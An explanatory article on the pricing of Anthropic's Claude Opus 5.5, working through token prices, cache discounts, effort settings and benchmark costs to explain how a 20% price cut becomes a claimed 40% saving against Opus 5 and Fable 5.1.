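# Claude Opus 5.5: its price and its place beside Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

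## What are Opus, Fable and Mythos, and what does a customer pay for?

Claude Opus 5.5 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on September 22, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it performs at the level of the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic also claims that the new model costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

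The second claim, the 40%, is an estimate for "typical workloads billed by token", according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*. The price per token is only 20% lower, so the 40% refers to the total bill, which also depends on how much text the model processes.

### The models

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Haiku is the cheapest, followed by Sonnet and then Opus. Anthropic's *Pricing* recommends Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the most complex reasoning.

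Fable and Mythos cost more than Opus, and they are the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that they differ only in their safeguards, the filters that block certain requests, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is generally available, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

The releases that matter here all fall within one summer:

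- **July 24, 2026: Opus 5.** The date is from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. Fable 5 had come out in June, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* pitched the new model as close to Fable 5 at half the price.
- **September 1: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.** Anthropic dates its own post only to the month, but AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) appeared the same day.
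- **September 22: Opus 5.5.**

Anthropic released two Opus models in two months, describing each as close to the current Fable at a much lower price. On November 9 it replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the launch comparison with Fable 5.1 reflects the top of the range as of September.

### What Anthropic bills for

Companies and developers mostly use the models through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a model and get text back. Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.

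Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the question, standing instructions, attached documents, and results from a web search or a program. Output tokens are everything it produces. Output costs five times as much as input on the models discussed here. Opus 5.5's list prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Much of the text a model processes is repeated from earlier requests, and customers can pay less for it by using a cache. Anthropic stores text that the model has already processed (a cache write), and the customer can reuse it in later requests (a cache read). A write costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the text is stored for five minutes, and twice the input price if it is stored for an hour. A read costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, and less on Opus 5.5 and the recent Fables. At the one-tenth rate, a five-minute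 cache saves money the first time the text is reused, with a total of 1.35 times the input price instead of 2. A one-hour cache saves money from the second reuse, when the total is 2.2 times the input price instead of 3.

The cache works from the beginning of the text forward, so nothing after a change matches what is stored. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the example of a conversation that runs cheaply for three turns until someone changes the instructions at the very top. The model then has to process the whole request again at full price. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that switching models in the middle of a session has the same effect in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

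Customers who can wait for their answers get another discount through batch processing, which halves the price of both input and output. They submit a large number of requests at once, and Anthropic works through them on its own schedule. This suits jobs such as sorting a hundred thousand support emails, but not live conversations. Batch and cache discounts can be combined.

A few charges aren't based on tokens. For example, web searches cost $10 per thousand, and an agent that runs on Anthropic's hosting service costs 8 cents an hour on top of its token charges.

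Customers can also subscribe instead of paying by token. In July 2026 the Pro plan cost $20 a month and the Max plan $100 to $200, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic doesn't bill subscribers per token, but it does measure their usage limits in tokens. A lower token price doesn't directly change what subscribers pay. They got higher limits when Opus 5.5 launched, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*. The 40% claim is about customers who pay by token.

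### Why an agent's bill looks different from a chat's

A Claude model doesn't store a conversation between requests, so each request contains all the previous turns plus whatever is new, and the model processes all of it. In a short chat this hardly matters. Suppose someone asks three questions of 200 tokens each and gets three answers of 400. The three requests contain 200, 800 and 1,400 tokens, for a total of 2,400, and the answers total 1,200. Since output costs five times as much per token as input, the answers make up about 70% of the bill.

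An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps. For example, it might open a file, run a test, read the error, edit the file and run the test again. Each step is a new request that contains the whole history, called the context. In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary job of ten steps, the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step then adds 5,000 tokens to the context, of which the model writes 1,000 and a tool returns 4,000.

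| Step | Tokens the model reads | Of these, reread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 60,000 |
| All ten steps | 425,000 | 360,000 |

The model reads the opening 20,000 tokens ten times, once as new text and nine times as a repeat. The text added in the first step is repeated eight times, the text added in the second seven times, and so on. Only 65,000 of the 425,000 tokens are new, and the other 85% are repeats. Doubling the number of steps to twenty more than triples the total, to 1.35 million tokens.

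At Opus 5 prices, this ten-step job would cost about $2.38 without a cache. With a cache, the 65,000 new tokens are billed as cache writes and the 360,000 repeated tokens as cache reads, which lowers the bill to about 84 cents. Cache reads are then only a fifth of the bill, although they make up most of the input. If the same agent ran for a hundred steps, they would be 70% of a bill of nearly $19.

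This helps to explain why descriptions of how much cache reads add to the cost vary. On its product page, Anthropic calls them "a large share" of the cost of long-running agentic work. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, reports a stronger statement from the company, that more than half of what customers pay for coding and agent jobs goes on cache reads. Both descriptions can be right if they refer to jobs of different lengths.

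Fable 5.1's pricing gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Axios reported that Anthropic kept Fable 5's input and output prices for the new model and cut the price of cache reads by 75%. Anthropic estimated that a typical bill would fall by 25%. If the whole saving came from the cache, cache reads must have been a third of the typical Fable 5 bill (three quarters of a third is a quarter). That is about their share of the invented agent's bill at twenty steps. The typical bill is presumably an average over short chats and very long jobs, so an individual customer could be far from it in either direction.

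### Effort and thinking

Before answering, a Claude model usually works through the problem in separate text, which Anthropic calls thinking. The customer may never see this text but pays for it as output, at the higher rate, so even a two-line answer can be expensive.

How much the model thinks depends on a setting called effort, which has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model at low effort keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks, while a model at max has no constraint on how deeply it thinks. Effort influences the amount of thinking but doesn't set a fixed budget, so a model at low effort still thinks about a problem that is hard enough, though less than it would at a higher level.

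According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before checking in with the user, as well as how much it thinks. Higher effort can therefore make an agent take more steps as well as longer ones, and the model rereads the context at every extra step. Two more rounds of checking in the ten-step job would increase the amount of reading by a third, but caching would limit the increase in the bill to about 22%.

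The default effort level matters because most customers probably never change it. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default as high for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and medium for Opus 5.5. A company that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else therefore also moves down one effort level, perhaps without noticing. Opus 5.5 doesn't let customers save more money by turning thinking off, whereas Opus 5 allows this at its lower effort levels.

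The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic notes that this is the case for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and it advises customers who move to Opus 5.5 to test the levels again on their own work.

### Price per token and cost per task

What a customer finally cares about is the cost per task, the full bill for finishing one piece of work. To get it, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by the price of that kind and add up the results:

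cost per task = (input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cache reads × their price) + (output × its price)

A new model can change every number in that sum. If all the prices fall by 20% but the model uses 25% more tokens of each kind, the customer pays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If it uses even more tokens than that, the customer pays more despite the lower prices.

Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, even though their token prices were the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

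The size of the gap also depends on the task. Every token price of Opus 5 was exactly half that of Fable 5, so with equal token use each job should have cost half as much. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* has figures from two tests. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks, the average was $8.23 a task for Opus 5 and $17.32 for Fable 5, a little under half. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations, it was $2.03 against $2.75, which is 74%. To end up there at half the price, Opus 5 must have used roughly half as many tokens again as Fable 5 did. (Only roughly, because another Claude model stepped in for some of Fable 5's blocked requests.)

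Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 has cheaper tokens and uses fewer of them per task. The saving depends on the effort level, however, because effort affects the number of tokens used. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the 40% saving holds at default effort, but that at max effort the new model costs more to run despite its cheaper tokens.

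## What does each model cost per token, and what is Opus 5.5 20% cheaper than?

Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper per token than Opus 5, the model it replaced. Compared with Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic says it matches on most work, its input and output tokens are 60% cheaper. These were the list prices in September 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write (five minutes) | Cache read |
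|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $6.25 | $0.50 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $0.25 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's price page. The other two come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on August 31, three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a row because all their prices are the same, although Anthropic vets organisations for Mythos access.

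The ratio of output price to input price is the same for all these models, and so is the ratio of cache write price to input price. Any two models therefore differ by the same percentage on all of these prices, with or without the batch discount.

Cache reads are different. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for them on Opus 5, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so they need a percentage of their own:

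| Opus 5.5 compared with | Input, output and cache writes | Cache reads |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% less | 60% less |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% less | 20% less |

The same two numbers happen to appear in both rows but in opposite places, so they are easy to mix up. They apply only to list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with some large customers case by case, so the gaps may differ for them.

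### Where the 20% comes from

Anthropic's product page describes the $4 and $20 prices as "20% below Opus 5". Several outlets reported this correctly, including Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* and EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%*.

Readers could still easily mistakenly think that Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1, because the opening of Anthropic's announcement compares Opus 5.5's performance with Fable 5.1 and its running cost with Opus 5 in one sentence. Someone who remembers only one of those names will probably remember Fable, since matching the top model is the more striking claim. Prices for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 do differ by 20%, but only for cache reads.

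The mistake would matter to anyone planning a budget, because a model 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 would cost $8 for input and $40 for output, twice the real price of Opus 5.5. Anthropic does charge $8 and $40 for Opus 5.5 in fast mode. It also charges those prices for Fable 5.2, the current Fable, according to a pricing guide from IntuitionLabs (2025). The guide's update of December 2, 2026 still lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, so its input and output tokens cost half as much as those of Fable 5.2.

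The 40% figure is also easy to misread. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% *less* to run than Opus 5, while its input and output tokens cost 40% *of* what Fable 5.1's cost. A 2026 headline on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (roughly, "Opus 5.5 is here! Performance overtakes Fable, cost as low as 40%"), could mean either. The article itself calculates that Opus 5.5's tokens cost 40% as much as those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which had the same input and output prices as Fable 5.1. It reports the estimated saving against Opus 5 separately.

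### Compared with older Opus models

Opus 5.5 is also 20% cheaper than Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which had the same $5 and $25 list prices as Opus 5. Anthropic last cut the Opus list price with Opus 4.5, down from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1.

However, customers coming from Opus 4.6 or earlier may need more tokens for the same text. According to Anthropic's price page in June 2026, Opus 4.7 and later models use a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and it may produce up to 35% more of them.

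If Opus 5.5 uses the newer tokenizer, as the wording suggests, a document that comes to 100,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 could come to 135,000 on Opus 5.5. Reading it would then cost 50 cents on Opus 4.6 and 54 cents on Opus 5.5, despite the lower price per token. The new tokenizer probably also explains a good part of why Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical prices. It shouldn't affect the comparison between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, since both came out after the change.

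### "60% cheaper" and "150% more expensive"

The VentureBeat article *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives two figures for the price gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Its full headline calls Opus 5.5's API price 60% cheaper, and its text calls Fable 5.1 150% more expensive.

Opus 5.5 is 60% cheaper than Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 is 150% more expensive than Opus 5.5. Input costs $4 per million tokens on Opus 5.5 and $10 on Fable 5.1, and the $6 difference is 60% of $10 but 150% of $4. The output prices, $20 and $50, give the same percentages. The second percentage sounds much more dramatic because it is measured against the lower price. In the same way, Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper than Opus 5, but Opus 5 is 25% more expensive than Opus 5.5.

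Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. For $100, a customer gets 5 million output tokens from Opus 5.5 or 2 million from Fable 5.1.

### How much cheaper is a whole job than on Fable 5.1?

Neither of those percentages covers cache reads, so the saving on a whole bill can be smaller than 60%. If the two models used exactly the same number of tokens of each kind, every dollar spent on Fable 5.1's cache reads would become 80 cents on Opus 5.5, and every other dollar spent on tokens would become 40 cents. That gives a simple formula:

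saving = 60% − 40% × (cache reads as a share of the Fable 5.1 bill)

With no cache reads the saving is 60%. If the bill were made up entirely of cache reads, it would be 20%.

The three-question chat and the agent from the previous section show where ordinary jobs might fall. In the more extreme case in the last row below, a company keeps a 500,000-token file in the cache and asks a thousand separate questions about it. Each question has 100 tokens and each answer, including thinking, has 500.

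| Job, with equal token counts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-question chat, no cache | $0.084 | $0.034 | 60% |
| Ten-step agent | $1.40 | $0.60 | 57% |
| Hundred-step agent | $18.00 | $9.82 | 45% |
| A thousand questions about one cached file | $157 | $113 | 28% |

The ten-step agent saves almost the full 60%. Although 85% of what it reads comes from the cache, those reads account for only 9 cents of its $1.40 cost on Fable 5.1. Cache reads make up 36% of the bill at a hundred steps and 79% in the last example.

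No real job's saving would fall to 20%, because someone has to pay to store the text before the model can reuse it, and the model always produces some output. Even if the invented agent continued until it filled its million-token context, after nearly 200 steps, the saving would be 39%. A job would save much less than that only if it reused a very large text many times, with little new text or output.

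Charges that don't depend on the model also reduce the percentage saved slightly. Anthropic's price page gives the example of an hour-long coding session on its hosting service, with 10,000 tokens of ordinary input, 40,000 cache reads and 15,000 output tokens. On Opus 5 it costs 52.5 cents, including 8 cents for hosting. At the other models' prices, the same session would cost 94 cents on Fable 5.1 and about 43 cents on Opus 5.5. The total is 54% lower on Opus 5.5 than on Fable 5.1, although the tokens are nearly 60% cheaper, because the hosting fee is the same.

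All of these examples assume that both models need the same number of tokens, and in practice they often don't.

### Why Fable's cache reads were cheaper than Opus 5's

According to Anthropic's price page in June 2026, a cache read cost a tenth of the input price on every Claude model. Cache reads therefore cost $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.50 on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for every kind of token.

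Fable 5.1 broke that pattern on September 1, when Anthropic cut the price of cache reads to $0.25. The cut applied only to the 5.1 models. Anthropic still charged $1.00 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the rate card that took effect the day before, so customers had to switch models to benefit.

The saving depends heavily on the length of the job. For the ten-step agent, moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lowers the cost by 16%, from $1.67 to $1.40. For the hundred-step agent, it lowers the cost by more than half, from $37.67 to $18.00. Anthropic's estimate of a 25% saving on a typical bill lies between the two.

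After the cut, Fable 5.1 cost half as much as Opus 5 for cache reads, but still twice as much for input, output and cache writes. With equal token counts, Fable 5.1 would be cheaper overall whenever cache reads made up more than two thirds of the Opus 5 bill, because the saving on cache reads would then exceed the extra cost of the other tokens. The invented agent reaches that point after about 87 steps. At a hundred steps, it costs $18.84 on Opus 5 and $18.00 on Fable 5.1.

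So for three weeks in September, the top model could be cheaper for a very long job, even if it used just as many tokens. This wouldn't have helped most customers, because the ten-step agent still cost 84 cents on Opus 5 and $1.40 on Fable 5.1, and many jobs are shorter than that.

Anthropic set the input price of Opus 5.5 at $4, 20% below that of Opus 5. This alone would have lowered the price of cache reads to $0.40, a tenth of the input price under the old rule. Anthropic also halved that fraction to a twentieth, so cache reads cost $0.20, 60% less than with Opus 5. These changes restored the usual price order on September 22. Every Opus 5.5 price is now below the matching Fable 5.1 price, so Fable 5.1 can be cheaper only if it uses fewer tokens.

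The new price for cache reads is low even by the standards of Anthropic's smaller models. Sonnet 5's cache reads were also $0.20 per million tokens, but its input and output tokens cost half as much as those of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 still has a bigger discount, with cache reads at a fortieth of its input price. At that ratio, Opus 5.5's cache reads would cost $0.10 per million tokens.

### Rivals' prices

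Opus 5.5's list price is near the middle of the market. On September 23, 凤凰网 gave the price of GPT-6 Astra as $10 for input and $50 for output. Franzen's price comparison listed OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 on September 22, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 and $4.25. EconoTimes reported on October 17 that Google was charging an introductory $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Argon until November 30, and that the price would rise on December 1 to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. These comparisons are rougher than those between Claude models because each company divides text into tokens differently. Some companies also charge more for long requests. xAI's Grok 4.7 cost $2 and $6 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and twice that for longer ones, whereas Opus 5.5 costs the same per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

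## How does a 20% price cut become a 40% saving?

Opus 5.5's running costs fell further than its list prices for two reasons. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60% and the other prices by 20%, and the model uses fewer tokens per task at its default settings. The cheaper cache reads probably matter more. If cache reads make up about a third of a typical bill, as Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5.1 suggests, the new prices alone save 33%. The model then needs to use only about 10% fewer tokens to bring the saving to 40%.

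### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic opens its announcement with the 40% figure, without conditions. The summary of that page in search results adds "on typical workloads". On its product page, Anthropic calls the figure an estimate and limits it to work billed by token. The developer suwa_nobu's *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった* (roughly, "Opus 5.5's '40% cheaper' came to 24% or 59% depending on the cache") quotes another sentence from the announcement, in which Anthropic attributes the figure to its own tests "at default settings".

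So the full claim is that a typical workload billed by token costs an estimated 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, presumably with both models at their default settings.

Anthropic doesn't say how many fewer tokens each task uses. It also doesn't say which jobs count as typical, as suwa_nobu points out, or how much of a typical bill comes from cache reads. The phrase "default settings" is clearer, because Anthropic lists each model's default effort.

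It's also unclear what kind of average the 40% is. For the invented agent in the first section, with equal token counts, the ten-step job costs 29% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, and the hundred-step job costs 48% less. The average of the two savings is 38%, but a customer who ran both jobs would pay 47% less in total, because the long job accounts for nearly all of the cost.

Anthropic's individual examples can be far from typical. Vonk repeats one from the announcement, in which an early tester used Opus 5.5 to audit and fix a codebase of 200,000 lines in under three hours. Opus 5 took more than twenty hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. If both models used the same mix of tokens, Opus 5.5's bill was at least 68% lower, so this customer saved much more than the estimate.

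### How much the new prices save on their own

Suppose that both models use exactly the same tokens, and let *s* be the share of the Opus 5 bill that goes on cache reads. On Opus 5.5, that part of the bill falls to 40% of what it was. The rest, which got 20% cheaper, falls to 80%. (This includes writes to the one-hour cache, which went from $10 to $8 per million tokens.) The new bill, as a fraction of the old one, is

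0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.4 × *s* = 0.8 − 0.4*s*

and the saving is whatever remains:

saving = 0.2 + 0.4*s*

A larger share of cache reads makes the saving larger, unlike in the comparison with Fable 5.1. The saving from prices can range from 20% to 60%. In the small test by suwa_nobu, it was 24% when most of the bill was for writing to the cache and 59% when nearly all of it was for reading from the cache.

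A change in token use multiplies the new bill. For the total saving to be 40%, the new bill has to be 0.6 of the old one, so token use has to change to

0.6 / (0.8 − 0.4*s*)

of its former level. This assumes that tokens of every kind change by the same percentage.

| Cache reads as a share of the Opus 5 bill | Saving from prices alone | Change in token use that gives 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% fewer |
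| 10% | 24% | 21% fewer |
| 25% | 30% | 14% fewer |
| 33% | 33% | 10% fewer |
| 50% | 40% | none |
| 70% | 48% | 15% more |

We don't know Anthropic's typical workload, but we can tell from the first row that Opus 5.5 used at most 25% fewer tokens on it. If the reduction were larger, the saving would be over 40% whatever the share of cache reads.

Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released six days after Opus 5.5, has the same prices as Sonnet 5, so any saving per task has to come from using fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts that saving at up to 30%. If Opus 5.5 also used 30% fewer tokens than its predecessor, it would cost at least 44% less per task. That is more than the 40% given for Opus 5.5, but the figures are consistent because 30% is a maximum and 40% is an estimate for typical work.

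### A worked example

A fairly long coding job might involve 5 million tokens of cache reads, 300,000 of cache writes, 50,000 of ordinary input and 100,000 of output. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for an agent that takes many steps.

| | Tokens | Cost on Opus 5 | Cost on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 5,000,000 | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Cache writes | 300,000 | $1.875 | $1.50 |
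| Input | 50,000 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Output | 100,000 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Total | 5,450,000 | $7.125 | $4.70 |

The job costs 34% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, although both models use the same number of tokens. Cache reads were 35% of the Opus 5 bill, and they account for $1.50 of the $2.43 saved.

A 40% saving would mean a bill of about $4.28. Opus 5.5 reaches that figure if it uses 9% fewer tokens of every kind. If only output tokens fell, they would have to fall by 21%. The figure for cache reads alone is 42%, because they are now so cheap that avoiding them saves little.

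The three-question chat from the first section, by contrast, has no cache, so the new prices lower its cost by exactly 20%, from 4.2 cents to about 3.4 cents. A 40% saving would require 25% fewer tokens overall. The customer's questions would stay the same length, so the model's answers would have to be about 29% shorter.

An agent can also save tokens by taking fewer steps. The hypothetical ten-step job costs 84 cents on Opus 5 and 60 cents on Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 finished it in eight steps, it would cost 48 cents, 42% less than on Opus 5. Cutting two of the ten steps reduces output by 20% but cache reads by almost a third, because the last steps reread the most.

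### What does a typical workload look like?

The saving depends on what share of the cost of agentic work comes from cache reads. Anthropic has called them "a large share" of the cost, which would fit the 35% in the worked example, but according to Vonk it has also called them the majority.

If cache reads make up at least half the bill, the new prices save at least 40%, even if Opus 5.5 uses as many tokens as Opus 5. The invented agent reaches this point at 42 steps. Using fewer tokens would increase the saving. With cache reads at half the bill, a 10% reduction in tokens would bring it to 46%.

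So if the model also uses fewer tokens and the total saving is still 40%, Anthropic's typical workload can't consist only of agentic work with mostly cache reads. The simplest explanation is that the workload also includes chats and short jobs, which save less.

A hypothetical customer spends two thirds of its Opus 5 budget on agents and the other third on work that doesn't use the cache. Cache reads make up half of the agents' bill. If Opus 5.5 uses 10% fewer tokens throughout, the agents cost 46% less, the other work costs 28% less, and the total bill falls by 40%.

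Cache reads make up a third of this customer's total bill. Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5.1 implies that they were also typically a third of the bill on Fable 5. Every price on Opus 5 was half as high, so the same mix of tokens would give the same share there. This evidence is only indirect, since customers may well use Fable and Opus for different jobs, but a third is probably the best available guess. That share would imply that Opus 5.5 uses about 10% fewer tokens than Opus 5 on typical work.

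If so, press coverage gave too much credit to the reduction in tokens. Franzen attributes the gap between the 20% price cut and the 40% saving to the model's lower token use. Digital Matters attributes most of the gap to the lower default effort, though it notes that work with a lot of caching saves well over 20%. But if cache reads are a third of the bill, their lower price accounts for 13 of the 20 percentage points, which leaves 7 for token use. Lower token use accounts for most of the gap only if cache reads are less than a quarter of the bill.

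### The lower default effort

Because the default effort is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, the 40% compares two models at different settings.

A model generally costs less when it thinks less, so customers could already have saved some tokens in July by switching Opus 5 to medium, but they would probably have got worse results. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 can work at the lower setting without this loss.

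Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* supports this with the company's own test results. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. On multistep changes to large codebases, it also took fewer steps and used fewer tokens. On several coding evaluations, Opus 5.5 at low effort came close to Opus 5 at high effort and cost much less.

In some tests, Opus 5.5 did better at its lowest effort setting than Opus 5 did at a high one. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) cites Anthropic's code review tests, in which Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort caught 72% of known bugs, compared with 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort read values from dense charts more accurately than Opus 5 at its highest, using a small fraction of the output tokens. Lowering the effort can't explain better results,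 so the model itself must have improved. However, these are the developer's own tests, and customers with other kinds of work may need more than medium effort.

The token saving may disappear when both models run at the same setting. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at any given setting, especially at xhigh and max, so customers who keep their old setting can expect longer turns and more output tokens.

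This matters for a company that has written "high" into its software instead of relying on the default. When it switches models, the effort stays at high, and it gets the lower prices but probably not the lower token use. In the worked example, 25% more output would reduce the saving from 34% to 27%. Output would have to more than double, to about 221,000 tokens, before the job cost as much as on Opus 5. (This leaves out the cost of rereading the extra text, so the real limit would be somewhat lower.)

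A company already running Opus 5 at medium is in a similar position. It pays less per token and should get better work, but it doesn't benefit from the lower default. To use fewer tokens, it could try Opus 5.5 at low.

It isn't possible to calculate exactly how much of the 40% comes from the better model and how much from the lower setting, because Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the same typical workload on Opus 5 at medium or on Opus 5.5 at high. But the formula does limit their combined share. The new prices save at least 20%, so the model and the setting together account for at most half of the 40%. If cache reads are a third of the bill, the model and the setting account for only about a sixth of the 40%.

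### Simple jobs that ran without thinking

Some customers had already gone further and turned thinking off on Opus 5. Digital Matters's examples are tagging content, classifying support tickets, extracting fields from forms and writing descriptions of images. Opus 5.5 rejects requests that turn thinking off, and Digital Matters recommends low effort instead. As Vonk points out, the 40% doesn't apply to these customers, who have to do the calculation themselves.

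Suppose a company classifies 100,000 support tickets of 500 tokens each, and the model answers each with a 10-token label. This costs $275 on Opus 5 without thinking. It would cost $220 on Opus 5.5 if the model didn't think, and it may skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort. But 28 tokens of thinking per ticket, or about 20 words, would cancel the saving. With 100 tokens of thinking per ticket, the bill would be $420, about 53% more than on Opus 5.

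No effort setting could produce a 40% saving here, because that would require a bill of $165 and the input alone costs $200. Such a company would do better to try a smaller model. Anthropic lists Haiku 5.5 from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output. At those prices the same tokens would cost $5.50, but the company would have to check that Haiku sorts its tickets well enough.

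## Does the 40% saving hold at other settings and in outside tests?

One outside test suggests that Opus 5.5 saves more than 40% at default settings. It saves nothing at max effort, where Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts it at $5.98 per task on version 4.3.2 of the firm's Intelligence Index. Opus 5 at max costs $5.86 per task on the same version.

### How the index measures cost

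Version 4.3.2 of the index combines ten evaluations. Some are agent jobs, such as office work and programming in a terminal, and others are closer to exam questions on physics or general knowledge. For each evaluation, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of input, cache writes, cache reads, thinking and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the ten results, using each evaluation's weight in the index. The measure therefore reflects the price cut on cache reads, which was the largest.

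The firm tested Opus 5.5 with fallback, so another Claude model answers any request the safeguards block. The score and the cost include any answers from that model.

### Results by effort level

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* has results for Opus 5 at all five effort levels, on the same version of the index. The table also includes Opus 5.5's tokens per task at max and its results at medium, both second-hand from Digital Matters.

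| Model and effort | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Output tokens, whole run | Cost of whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | about 119,000 | $5.98 | 260 million | $8,708 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | about 51 | – | about $1.20 to $1.30 | – | – |
| Opus 5, max | 51 | 73,000 | $5.86 | 140 million | $7,275 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 50 | 61,000 | $4.88 | 111 million | $5,868 |
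| Opus 5, high | 48 | 46,000 | $3.61 | 81 million | $4,332 |
| Opus 5, medium | 45 | 29,000 | $2.19 | 49 million | $2,732 |
| Opus 5, low | 39 | 15,000 | $1.10 | 26 million | $1,561 |

Digital Matters reported that Opus 5.5 at medium matched Opus 5's max score for a little over a fifth of the cost, or roughly $1.20 to $1.30 per task. It also reported 73,000 tokens per task for Opus 5 at max, which matches Artificial Analysis's number. The 119,000 figure for Opus 5.5 is plausible, since its total output for the run was nearly twice that of Opus 5. The medium result needs more caution because it rests on a single report and many conclusions depend on it.

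If it's right, a customer who moves from Opus 5 at its default setting (high) to Opus 5.5 at its default (medium) pays about 65% less per task on this index, a much bigger saving than Anthropic claims, and the score rises by about three points.

Much of the 40% saving comes from the lower setting. Opus 5 costs 39% less at medium than at high, so in July its users could have had almost the same saving by switching to medium, though they would have lost three points. Opus 5.5 at medium scores about three points higher than Opus 5 at high, which supports Anthropic's argument that the new model can work at the lower setting without getting worse.

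Even with both models at medium, Opus 5.5 would be 41 to 45% cheaper. This is a little surprising because Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting. But the warning is mainly about xhigh and max, and a model that thinks longer per turn can still finish in fewer turns. The price cuts also account for much of the saving.

The index probably isn't much like Anthropic's "typical workloads". Output accounts for about a third of the cost of Opus 5 at high effort, so cache reads can't be more than about two thirds, and the new prices alone can't save more than 47%. To reach the 65% saving, Opus 5.5 must have used about a third fewer tokens, or fewer still if cache reads were a smaller part of the bill. On Anthropic's typical workload, token use can't have fallen by more than a quarter. The index tasks are difficult, and a change in effort probably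 affects them more than it affects a typical customer's work.

### Why max effort costs more

Every token price fell by at least 20%, so Opus 5.5 at max would have cost no more than $4.69 per task if token use had stayed the same. It cost $5.98, so it must have used at least 28% more tokens overall. Output tokens rose more, by 63% according to the second-hand figure.

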